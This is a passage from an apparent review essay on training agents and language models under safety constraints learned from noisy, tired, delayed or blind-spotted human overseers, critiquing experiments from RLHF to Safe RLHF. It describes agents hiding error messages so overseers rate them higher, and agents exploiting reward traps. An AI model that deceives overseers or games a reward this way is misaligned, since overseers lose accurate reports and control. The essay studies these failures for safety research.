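*ROPO* (2024), a paper on training language models with noisy comparisons, contains an equivalent formula. At a flip rate $e$ of 10%, a 90% preference appears as 82% and a 60% preference as 58%. If the flip rate is below one half, each preference stays on the same side of 50%, but its distance from 50% shrinks by the factor $1-2e$.

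To recover $p$, a learner must compute $(q-e)/(1-2e)$, and the division magnifies sampling error in $q$. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the accuracy of clean labels takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many noisy ones. The factor is about 1.6 at a flip rate $e$ of 10%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a bound for language models that depends on the flip rate in the same way. Their method corrects each label's contribution to training so that the flips have no effect on average. This correction requires the flip rate, which they assume is known in the proof and tune in practice.

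Without a correction for overseers' mistakes, the learned costs are too close together. If two runs differ in cost by 3, careful overseers pick the safer one 95% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. If 10% of their choices are randomly flipped, they pick it 86% of the time, and fitting the model to that figure gives a difference of 1.8. The share can't exceed 90% however bad the worse run is, so the fitted difference can't exceed 2.2. Random mistakes therefore don't change the ranking of runs, but they lower the estimated cost of very bad runs, which the ordinary model already underestimates.

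### Rare dangers

Overseers who label segments as safe or unsafe may miss dangers at one rate and raise false alarms at another. If 1% of 10,000 segments are unsafe, and overseers miss 10% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones, they correctly flag 90 segments and wrongly flag 495. Only about 15% of their "unsafe" labels are right, even though they labelled 95% of all segments correctly.

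These labeling errors do little harm if the same states recur often. A hazard is labeled "unsafe" 90% of the time and a safe patch of floor 5% of the time, so a majority rule like RLSF's classifies both correctly. With camera images, however, a network has to learn which images are alike, and 85% of its "unsafe" examples show nothing unsafe.

Overseers' mistakes do more to distort a limit on the share of unsafe segments. If the limit is 2%, this agent is well within it, but the overseers flag 5.85% of its segments as unsafe. Even a perfectly safe agent would appear to exceed the limit, because they would flag 5% of its segments.

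Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, correct for unequal error rates when a vision-language model judges whether an agent has finished a task. Applied here, their formula subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and divides by one minus both error rates:

$$\frac{0.0585-0.05}{1-0.05-0.10}=0.01.$$

That is exactly right, but the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Estimating that rate at 4% instead of 5% would give 2.2% unsafe segments, and estimating it at 6% would give a negative number. Measuring the rate this precisely takes many labels known to be correct. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their tasks for this. They also point out that wrongly rewarding a failure does more damage than overlooking a success, because it reinforces the wrong behaviour. The equivalent mistake for a safety constraint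 is labelling something dangerous as safe.

People miss danger more often when it is rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for road hazards.

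These findings make the sceptics' estimate of labelling time look too low. Saunders and colleagues reached their figure of 110 days by assuming that the overseer recognises every example. An overseer who misses 40% would need about 185 days and would wrongly label 80 more examples "safe".

Researchers have tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, and only one increased detection. It added short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. ReQueST and similar methods might have some of the same benefit, because they deliberately show overseers more danger than an agent would normally produce.

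### Tired and late overseers

Since 1948, laboratory studies have found that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that a tired observer may become worse at telling signals from everything else, or may start to require more evidence before reporting one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites researchers who attribute much of the decline to the second change. That change would be bad for a learned constraint because it would push overseers' errors towards "safe" instead of scattering them in both directions.

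Vigilance can decline quickly. In an experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people's ability to distinguish targets fell considerably over 18 minutes, though less when they received regular feedback on their performance. By comparison, Saunders and colleagues' overseers spent hours on each Atari game.

When an overseer tires during training, the agent can seem to be getting safer. If 10% of an agent's segments are unsafe throughout a session, and the overseer catches 90% of them at the start but 60% at the end, the flagged share falls from 9% to 6%. The agent hasn't changed, but a model fitted to the later labels would learn lower costs. Showing the overseer some of the early segments again at the end would reveal the drift.

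When overseers react late, their feedback labels the wrong behaviour as unsafe. For example, a robot might act ten times a second while its overseer takes 0.7 seconds, or seven steps, to press stop. If the robot crosses the edge of a hazard for three steps, it is back on safe floor by the time it stops. A learner that treats the step at which the overseer intervened as unsafe would learn to avoid the safe floor.

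*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) assumes the overseer intervenes when the total error over a window of recent states exceeds a threshold, or immediately after a critical error. The method spreads the cost over the states in that window. For the robot, a window of ten steps would contain the three hazardous ones and seven harmless ones. If the robot enters the hazard from many directions, the harmless states vary from run to run, and the learner can learn that they are harmless. If it always takes the same path, more runs won't help the learner tell the harmless states from the hazardous ones.

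A late label does much less harm if the learner knows which behaviour it refers to. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) analysed a simpler problem in which the learner repeatedly picks two options and learns later which was better. With random delays, the extra loss from the delay depends on the average delay and not on the number of rounds, so it becomes negligible over a long run.

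### Voting

The standard remedy for individual mistakes is to ask several people. If three overseers make independent errors 20% of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3=0.104.$$

A majority vote among three people lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and a vote among five lowers it to 5.8%. But for training a model on random errors of this kind, labeling more comparisons once each takes fewer labels than voting. By the formula for random flips, training on single labels with a 20% error rate takes about 2.8 times as many labels as training on clean ones. Three-person votes require only 1.6 times as many comparisons, but each comparison needs three labels, so the total is 4.8 times as many labels. Voting makes more sense when a single decision matters, such as whether to block an action.

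Getting a second opinion only on flagged segments also makes sense. In the rare-danger example, a second independent overseer would review 585 segments instead of 10,000. About 77% of the segments that both overseers flagged would be unsafe, up from 15%, but the share of unsafe segments missed would rise from 10% to 19%.

All these figures hold only if overseers make errors independently. If the camera can't show ice, every overseer will call the icy floor safe, however many there are. If 5% of dangers are invisible in this way, voting can't bring the share of missed dangers below 5%. Even errors of attention may not be independent. Having two people search together, one of the seven remedies for missing rare targets, didn't increase detection.

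### Different standards

Overseers can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. For example, two of the delivery robot's overseers might never want it to cross the busy yard (a budget of 0), while a third would accept a crossing on 60% of trips (a budget of 0.6). The average budget is 0.2, so the robot crosses on one trip in five. None of them wants this, because two regard every crossing as a violation and the third thinks the robot is wasting time. The median budget, 0, would at least match what two of them want.

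Averaging costs can be just as misleading. Suppose one overseer assigns a cost of 1 to the yard and 0 to a second short cut through a flower bed, while another does the reverse, and each sets a budget of 0.2. The averaged cost of either short cut is 0.5, so the robot may go through the yard on 40% of its trips, twice what the first overseer allows. With two separate constraints, it could take each short cut on 20% of trips, which would satisfy both overseers and allow just as many short trips.

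This distortion can't be detected from the labels. When half the overseers call a run safe and half call it unsafe, a Bradley-Terry model estimates that the run's cost is exactly at the budget. Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty of that estimate.

### The loss that more labels cannot remove

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a learner loses when its feedback is imperfect. In each of $K$ episodes, the agent runs its current policy once and a fixed reference policy once. Then each of $M$ sources, which may be people or programs, labels one of the two runs as better.

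The theory assumes an ideal overseer whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula or a similar one. Each real source of feedback may deviate from this ideal in its own way, but the gaps between its choice probabilities and the ideal ones must add up to no more than $\omega$ over all $K$ episodes. The sources must also choose independently of one another, given the two runs being compared.

Regret adds up, over all episodes, how much less often the ideal overseer would favour the agent's current policy over the reference than it would favour the best policy. If the agent already knows how its environment responds to its actions, Shi and colleagues' algorithm keeps regret to roughly

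$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega,$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the reward. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and an average deviation of 0.01 per episode, the first term is 50 and the second is 100. Using 100 sources cuts the first term to 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Longer training doesn't help with the second term either. Per episode, the first term shrinks towards zero, while the second stays at 0.01 for as long as the sources keep making the same mistakes.

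No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, and the ideal overseer would prefer one of them to the reference 51% of the time and the other 50% of the time. Each real source prefers either action to the reference 50% of the time, so it deviates from the ideal overseer by at most 0.01 per episode. The sources' labels then contain no information about which action is better, and the agent can only guess, however many sources it has.

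Treating the labels as unbiased can be far worse, because regret can then grow as $\omega\sqrt{K}$, up to the maximum of $K$, which the formula reaches in the example. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to episodes where the learned model is uncertain. However, their algorithm needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance, and the guarantee fails if the true value is higher. If the agent also has to learn how its environment works, it incurs a further loss that extra sources don't reduce, since they all label the same runs.

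The assumption that matters for the dispute over scaling is that $\omega$ limits the deviations whatever policies the agent tries. A hidden danger might lead every source to favour a run with a probability 0.3 too high. If the agent can encounter this danger in every episode, $\omega$ is at least $0.3K$, and no algorithm can guarantee that regret per episode will fall to zero. Under the theory, that guarantee holds only if the overseers' average error also falls to zero as training continues.

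Even small regret wouldn't guarantee a safe agent, because the theory includes a reward but no budget. The theory also compares every source of feedback with one ideal overseer. Shi and colleagues leave for future work the case where people legitimately want different things.

### Seeing only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined how a persistent blind spot might arise when overseers judge sensibly but see only part of the agent's behaviour. In their main example, an agent installs software and the overseer reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages so they never reach the log.

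In a made-up example, a failed installation is worth −5, or −6 if the agent also hides the error, and doing nothing is worth 0. An overseer who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try, so the overseer rates it −0.6. A visible failure gets −5. Training therefore favours hiding the error unless the overseer thinks a hidden failure is more than about 83% likely.

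The overseer's 10% may have been right for the agent's earlier behaviour, but it becomes wrong when training changes that behaviour without the overseer knowing. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would give correct feedback on average, but they call this case unrealistic.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves a general result for settings where what happens fully determines what the overseer sees. If the policy that looks best to overseers is truly worse than the best policy, and the best policy looks worse to them, then the one that looks best must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, overseers overrate it by more than they overrate the truly best policy. In overjustification, it gives up real performance in a way that makes overseers underrate it less. For example, an agent might print a long log nobody wants because the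 overseer would take a short one for idleness. At least one fault must be present because a policy that is truly 3 points worse but looks at least as good must gain at least 3 points from overseers' errors, which can come only from more overrating or less underrating. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive.

Human evaluators made this kind of mistake in a 2017 experiment. They watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes gave the hand credit when it was only in front of the ball.

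One response is to interpret feedback based on what the overseer believed. Lang and colleagues showed that even with unlimited comparisons, this can still leave several reward functions that fit the feedback. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a learner can infer only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the overseer thinks each is. The learner could assign a very high value to success with the errors suppressed and still match every answer. This resembles the gravel and traffic problem, except that a second site won't help unless the overseer can see more there.

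In four small tests with a simulated overseer, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that took the overseer's beliefs into account found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity about the reward remains, small errors in the model of the overseer's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward.

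Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a belief more simply, as a list of features and how strongly the person thinks each is present. If evaluators praise the robot hand because they think it grasped the ball, the learner should credit grasping and not the hand's actual position. The ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the feature combinations people believe they saw can reproduce every combination that can really occur.

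This condition shows how a blind spot limits feedback. If overseers never believe that ice is present, its strength is zero in every belief, so their feedback can't be used to learn how much they would mind it. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of large general-purpose AI models instead of an exact list of human features, but their paper is purely theoretical.

*RLHS* (2025) takes a more practical approach and asks for feedback after people have seen how things turned out. There is less room for error in judging a past outcome than in predicting one. Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm had a similar advantage, since its labels marked sweets that were already on the table. But asking later works only if the person giving the label can eventually see the harm. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead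 trains a second model to search the full record for deception, with a guarantee that still holds if there are some mistakes in checking that model's reports.

The agent's own view may also be incomplete. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analysed that case in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, and their bound on the error in the learned reward has a similar form. More comparisons shrink one part of the bound, but not the part that comes from the agent's faulty model of its surroundings.

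### What each side needs from people

A system can learn a safety constraint from overseers who make mistakes. If they make random mistakes on 40% of comparisons, collecting 25 times as many labels can compensate, and measuring the error rates makes it possible to correct for false alarms. But different overseers need to miss different things, and their errors must not grow when the agent changes its behaviour. For rare dangers, overseers also need to stay alert when almost nothing happens, and research on visual search gives little reason to expect that.

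Even with careful overseers, a single danger that they all overlook is enough to make a learned constraint unsafe, provided that the agent can reach it and earns more by going there. A patch of ice that no overseer noticed matters if it is on the robot's quickest route, but hardly at all if it is in a corner with no deliveries. Sceptics therefore have to show that blind spots tend to occur where the agent can earn more reward. Agreement among overseers is not evidence that they have no blind spots, since people with the same blind spot would miss the same danger and still agree. Finding such a blind spot requires labels from someone who saw more of what happened.

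## Experiments with imperfect human feedback

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents with rewards learned from comparisons, made either by people or by a program that knew the true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on about 700 human comparisons usually did only slightly worse than agents trained on the same number from the program. On seven Atari games, agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer comparisons from the program. The researchers suspected that the human comparisons were less useful because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which left too many comparisons from the same stretch of play.

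In two cases people did better than the program. They were told to prefer runs in which Ant, the four-legged robot, stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. In Enduro, a racing game, they gave credit for catching up with other cars, although the game's score counts only overtaking. A label can therefore differ from the true reward and still help an agent learn a task. Generous labels are riskier when an agent has to learn a safety constraint, which none of these agents had to do. For example, an overseer who gives a car credit for almost stopping at a red light is teaching it to slow down and then drive through.

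*B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, replaced people with programs that imitate human failings. One simulated teacher picks the wrong clip 10% of the time. Others answer partly at random, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, call similar clips a tie, or judge mostly by the end of a clip. Wrong answers hurt the algorithms' performance on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. The teacher that judges mostly by the end of a clip matters most for safety, because its error is systematic. It would consistently approve of a robot that hits a fence early in the clip and then drives well.

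### Labels flipped at random

Most later simulations use a simpler fault, in which a program flips a fixed share of the labels. Gong and colleagues did this to their own method, PreSa, which learns a policy directly from recordings. PreSa gives each segment $\tau$ a score $\psi(\tau)$, which is high if the policy is more likely to take the recorded actions than a reference policy that imitates all the recordings. With $y=1$ for a "safe" label and $y=-1$ for an "unsafe" one, the policy learns to match people's task comparisons subject to

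$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-y(\psi(\tau)-z)}}\right]\ge\delta,$$

where $z$ is the average score of all segments. The policy must favour safe segments and avoid unsafe ones strongly enough to predict the labels with an average probability of at least $\delta$.

The noise test used four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a drone moves along a track or in a circle. The table gives PreSa's cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit. Each figure is an average over three cost limits and three training runs. The second column is based on the paper's counts of safe and unsafe segments, also averaged over the three limits.

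| Task | Segments truly safe | Cost, no flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 29% | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| Ball, circle | 26% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Drone, run | 61% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Drone, circle | 26% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

PreSa kept within the limit on all four tasks with 10% of the safety labels wrong, on three with 20% wrong and on two with 30% wrong. The cost rose overall on every task except the drone's running task, perhaps because that was the only one where most segments were safe. At a flip rate of 30%, about a fifth of the "safe" labels on that task were wrong. On the other three tasks, more than half were wrong because unsafe segments were so common.

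Flipped labels also make the constraint impossible to meet without fitting some of the wrong ones. Gong and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.95 on these tasks. At a flip rate of 30%, a policy that judged every segment correctly would agree with only 70% of the labels, so the multiplier would keep rising and push the policy to fit the wrong labels too. Lowering $\delta$ would avoid this, but would require knowing the flip rate.

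The agents' reward did not reveal that they had become less safe. On the drone's circling task, the normalised reward rose from 0.54 to 0.61 as the safety labels got worse, because a less careful drone gets more done. When Gong and colleagues instead flipped the task comparisons and left the safety labels alone, the cost stayed within the limit on all four tasks, but the drone's reward for circling fell to 0.18. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* describes agents that learned what was safe from the comparisons but received the reward for each new task separately. Randomly flipping the comparisons made these agents less safe but hardly changed their task reward.

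Gong and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that PreSa consistently outperformed its rivals under noise. One rival marks a segment as good only if it is both safe and preferred. With 30% of safety labels flipped, it had a cost of 0.13 on the ball's running task, where PreSa broke the cost limit. But the rival's cost on that task was 4.79 with correct labels and 0.04 with 10% of them wrong. Wrong labels are unlikely to make a method that much safer, so something besides the noise probably differed between the runs.

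Among these experiments, these four tasks also come closest to testing noise and task size together. A drone is harder to control than a ball, so the same noise might do more damage to its results. On the running task, going from no flipped labels to 30% raised the ball's cost by 1.40 and slightly lowered the drone's. On the circling task, it raised the ball's cost by 0.46 and the drone's by 0.69. These results show no trend with task size, and a trend would be unreliable anyway because the share of safe segments also changed. PreSa also met the cost limit on all four tasks when the labels were correct. On the paper's 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its average cost was 1.23 without any flips, so a noise test there would have started with the average already over the limit.

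Gong and colleagues do prove that a policy's agreement with the labels it trained on is close to its agreement with new ones, with a gap that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels. They overstate this result when they conclude that a policy that looks safe on the data will very probably stay safe in use. The proof covers only new segments from the same source, labelled by the same overseers. If those overseers all miss icy floors, a policy can keep agreeing with their labels and still be unsafe on ice. The new policy may also produce segments unlike any in the recordings, which the proof does not cover.

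### Late takeovers

People don't decide at random whether to answer correctly, and some experiments have recorded how they actually give feedback. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot policy failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have taken over. More than half of the marks differed by over ten frames (a third of a second). For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames (over three seconds), even though the same person was judging the same recording each time and had no live robot to supervise.

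An agent that learns from takeovers usually receives a small penalty for the step just before each one. If the timing of takeovers varies, the same action is penalized only some of the time. An ordinary agent averages these outcomes. GAINS instead estimates the full spread of possible returns for several candidate actions and picks the one whose worse outcomes are least bad.

Suppose one action always returns 4, and another returns 10 or −1 with equal probability. An ordinary agent prefers the second because its average return is higher, at 4.5. An agent that considers only the worse half of the outcomes compares 4 with −1 and picks the first.

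Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated manipulation tasks. On the one that looks hardest, pushing three boxes into place, it reached 94% success, 44% higher than an earlier method that treats every takeover as an exact sign of failure. The final policy broke none of the safety rules against leaving the workspace, moving too fast and self-collision. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4% and led to 28 more violations during training. On two real arms, which had to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug, GAINS passed 90% success within an hour.

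The study is good evidence that a robot can learn from people whose timing is poor. It is weaker evidence that GAINS succeeds because it handles poor timing, since the researchers never varied how inconsistent the takeovers were. A change to the loss function that helps the agent learn from rare, large rewards raised success by 30.7%, more than the cautious choice of actions did, and this change has nothing to do with takeovers. In the simulated tasks, people chose only when to intervene, and a trained program carried out the corrections. GAINS itself had trained that program for the two tasks where it had its clearest lead. The simulator also penalised safety violations directly, so the agent did not learn about danger from the operators alone.

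Estimating the spread in the feedback helps when an operator is sometimes early and sometimes late. An operator who is always half a second late penalizes the same wrong step every time, so the feedback has no such spread to indicate the error.

### Scores that drift

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings from an earlier study in which 50 people watched an agent learn and rated its play on a continuous scale from −1 to 1 as they watched. The agent played bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek against one opponent, and saw only images. Each person gave five minutes of feedback in bowling and ten in each of the other games. The agent then trained for another 15 or 50 minutes on a reward model fitted to the scores.

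Ji and Chen found that the same person often gave very different scores to similar-looking moments. They think people become stricter over time, rewarding an agent for trying at first and later expecting it to make progress. They therefore compare scores only within five-second windows. If someone's scores have fallen by 0.5 since the start of the session, both scores in a pair have fallen by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes. Ten consecutive scores give 45 pairs, and the model treats a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range.

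Some of what Ji and Chen call inconsistency may be good judgement. Each scored moment consisted of three camera images. In a treasure hunt, walking into an empty room is sensible the first time and a waste of time the fourth, but the images look the same. A person who scored the two visits differently would be right, but the agent's record would lack the information needed to tell them apart.

With feedback from the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests, this version beat the earlier method, which fits the raw scores, in all three games. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than the earlier method in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on each pair. Voting gave the best results in every game with either group. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat a reward that experts wrote by hand.

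Some of that gain comes from using 50 people's feedback instead of one person's. A single model trained on everyone's data is a fairer comparison. It did better than voting in bowling but worse in the other two games, so voting probably helps when the task is more complex. People with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group, and their models cast 29% to 30% of the votes on the winning side. If those models had made many random errors, they should have been on the losing side more often. They may have been no worse than the others, or the whole group may have tended to make the same mistakes. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because voting removes only errors that people don't share.

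Ji and Chen measured task performance, not safety. Using their comparisons to learn a constraint would also require safe/unsafe labels, since comparisons alone don't show whether a run exceeds the budget.

### Asking people about safety separately

The human trial by Gong and colleagues, on a simulated intersection and U-turn, is the only one here in which people labelled safety directly. The researchers collected task comparisons, safety labels, and comparisons of whole performances in which people weighed progress and safety together. They gathered each kind of answer in a separate session, and the people who judged the final policies didn't know which method had produced each run.

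A policy trained on the combined answers behaved safely in 80% of runs at the intersection and 73% on the U-turn. PreSa, which received the two kinds of answer separately, behaved safely in 87% and 83%. Each figure comes from 30 runs, ten from each of three trained policies, so the difference at the intersection is about two runs. The results fit the idea that separate safety questions help, but they could easily be due to luck.

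The trial also doesn't show how well PreSa handles human error, because nobody measured how much error there was. The result is impressive if the labellers agreed with one another only 70% of the time, but the test was easy if they agreed 99% of the time.

### Working out whom to trust

A crowd contains careful and careless people, and a learner that can tell them apart need not count every vote equally. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated four trainers who say whether an action was right or wrong. Their answers are correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. If a trainer is correct with probability $C$, each "right" multiplies the weight of the action by

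$$\frac{C}{1-C},$$

and each "wrong" divides it by the same number. The factors for the four trainers are 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43. Approval from the fourth trainer counts against an action, because that trainer is wrong more often than not.

Suppose the best trainer rejects an action and the other three approve it. A majority vote would accept the action, but the factors above multiply its weight by $4\times1.5\times0.43/9\approx0.29$, so the agent becomes less likely to choose it.

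The agent doesn't know these percentages at the start. It guesses which actions are best, estimates each trainer's reliability from how well their answers fit the guesses, and uses those estimates to improve the guesses. The researchers tested this method in a small version of Pac-Man with 25 squares, two pellets and a ghost. An agent that assumed its trainers were 80% reliable did badly when the true figure was lower. An agent that estimated their reliability did well even when the true figure was 20%, although an agent that knew the figure from the start did better.

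They also used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chooses insulin doses. They measured how much of the time the patient's blood glucose stayed in a healthy range during training. For a virtual child, this rose from 37% without feedback to 50% when the agent asked the four trainers about randomly chosen actions, and to 54% when it asked about the actions it was least sure of. For a virtual adult, the figures were 61%, 80% and 89%. Feedback from four unreliable trainers was clearly better than none, but the researchers didn't run the glucose task with all trainers weighted equally, so it isn't clear how much the reliability estimates contributed.

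All of these experiments used a learning method that keeps a table of states and actions. Erskine and colleagues acknowledge that this method doesn't scale well to complex or high-dimensional tasks.

The more basic limitation is that the agent's first guesses come from the environment's own reward, which it receives along with the human feedback. What it learns from that reward gives it an independent reason to distrust a trainer who is usually wrong. When people teach a safety constraint because nobody can write it down, the learner has no such reference and can judge them only by how well they agree with one another. If three overseers miss the ice and one sees it, the one who is right looks unreliable.

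### A crowd with different aims

People also disagree because they want different things. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* simulates a crowd whose members have different goals, such as moving fast or slowly, but the same safety standard. Each person's reward is

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where $z$ stands for the person's hidden aim. The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe step and zero otherwise. If $K$ is more than twice the length of a run times the largest task reward per step, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, and a reward model trained on unlimited answers will rank them that way too. For runs of 100 steps with a task reward of at most 1 per step, $K$ has to exceed 200.

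That is a strong assumption because it means nobody would accept even one unsafe step, however much it improved task performance. It is more plausible for hitting a pedestrian than for briefly exceeding a speed limit.

Such a model's output can be added to the reward for a new task, but the model also captures what the crowd wants besides safety. If one group supplies most of the answers, the model can end up reflecting only that group's aims. The paper's method instead sorts the answers into likely types of people, learns a behaviour for each type that those people would approve of, and trains a policy that switches between these behaviours to earn the new reward. If every behaviour is safe, the combination should be safe too, and the paper proves a limit on violations that depends on how far the behaviours are from ideal.

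In six simulated tasks, the two versions of the method had on average 2% to 3% of the safety cost of an agent that pursued only the task. They earned 92% to 93% of the reward of an agent that knew the true safety rule. Making one group's answers ten times as common as the others' changed the average results by less than 0.02, whereas simply adding the rewards lost at least 0.1. Results declined only modestly as the number of different users increased. The experiment varied the size of the crowd and the share of randomly flipped answers separately, so it doesn't show whether a larger crowd compensates for noise.

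The method recovers whatever standard the crowd shares, including its blind spots.

### Treating disagreement as a warning

When overseers disagree about a place, an agent could simply avoid it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, turns this into a formula. The agent keeps five estimates of the value of each action, and three simulated annotators score the reward. Instead of choosing the action with the highest average value $\mu$, the agent chooses the one with the highest

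$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the spread of the agent's own estimates and $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the annotators' scores. With the paper's settings, the denominator is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$.

The main test was a grid with a goal worth 10 and traps that appear to be worth 4 but harm the true objective. On a grid of 36 squares, an ordinary agent visited the single trap about 16 times in the measured period, while Singha's agent hardly visited it. Singha's agent made 4 visits when the formula left out the spread among annotators and 9 when it left out the spread of the agent's own estimates, so the annotators' spread contributed less. Singha also added 10% to 30% random noise to the annotations and reports that violations stayed close to zero, while those of rival methods rose almost in proportion to the noise.

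The annotators' design explains much of this success. According to the paper's appendix, each annotator gives the true reward plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first annotator and 0.3 for the second, while the third has 0.2 in ordinary places and 1.0 in traps. The typical spread between the three is therefore about 0.6 in a trap and 0.2 elsewhere, so the agent can use their disagreement to locate the traps. Extra random noise increases the spread and makes the agent more cautious. The noise test could therefore have made the agent too cautious, but it was unlikely to send it into a trap.

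Other results in the paper are hard to rely on. For a grid of 100 squares with three traps, one table lists 10 trap visits in the last 100 episodes and another lists 274. In the second table, the agent's average reward was 1.23. Walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8, so the agent can rarely have reached it. Singha also tested the method on Walker2d, the simulated walking robot, and treated a return of 110 as proper walking and returns of about 350 as a sign of cheating. But in tests by Li and colleagues, agents that obeyed a speed limit on a version of Walker2d had returns of around 3,000.

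The formula would also make a dangerous action more attractive to the agent when the agent was less sure about it. Dividing by a number above 1 shrinks a positive value but raises a negative one towards zero, so an action with an estimated value of −10 and a total spread of 1 gets a score of −5. Singha's proofs that the formula penalises uncertainty assume that the value isn't negative, which is a poor fit for penalties and costs.

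Singha's approach depends on the explicit assumption that the learned reward can be badly wrong only where the agent or the annotators are uncertain. The assumption fails when they confidently share a mistake. If all three annotators score a trap as 4 every time, their spread is zero, and after enough visits the agent's five estimates agree as well. The denominator then falls to 1, so the trap keeps its full value. Singha acknowledges that the method would preserve annotators' biases "while becoming robust to their inconsistency".

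The other experiments have the same weakness. Random flips don't depend on what the segment shows, and Erskine and colleagues' trainers make mistakes independently of one another. The real people in the studies of takeovers and scores may well have shared blind spots, but nobody checked. There is reasonable evidence that an agent can tolerate random mistakes in 10% of its safety labels, and sometimes considerably more, in small simulators, but very little evidence that it can tolerate a mistake that most of its overseers share.

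This is partly because random errors are easier to simulate. Flipping labels at random requires no information about the task, but to simulate a shared blind spot, the experimenter has to decide what the overseers can't see. Lang and colleagues did this for overseers who saw only part of what happened, but their tests were small.

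## Safety constraints learned from people for language models

Language models are the largest agents that researchers have trained under a safety cost learned from people. They write free text instead of steering a robot around an arena, so optimists can cite them as evidence that learned constraints scale. Safe RLHF, which started this line of work, adds a constraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers.

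### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) began with Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that gave harmful answers to 53% of the study's test prompts. Suppose someone asks it how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so a person choosing the better answer has to weigh one quality against the other. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers judge the two separately. The crowdworkers first labelled each answer, calling it harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm.

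A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula. A separate cost model learned from the harm comparisons and the labels together. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, its training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(y_1)-\hat C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1\hat C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\hat C(y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term ranks the two answers. The others push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, which is the same device that PbCRL uses to place the budget.

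Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to guarantee and limited the average instead:

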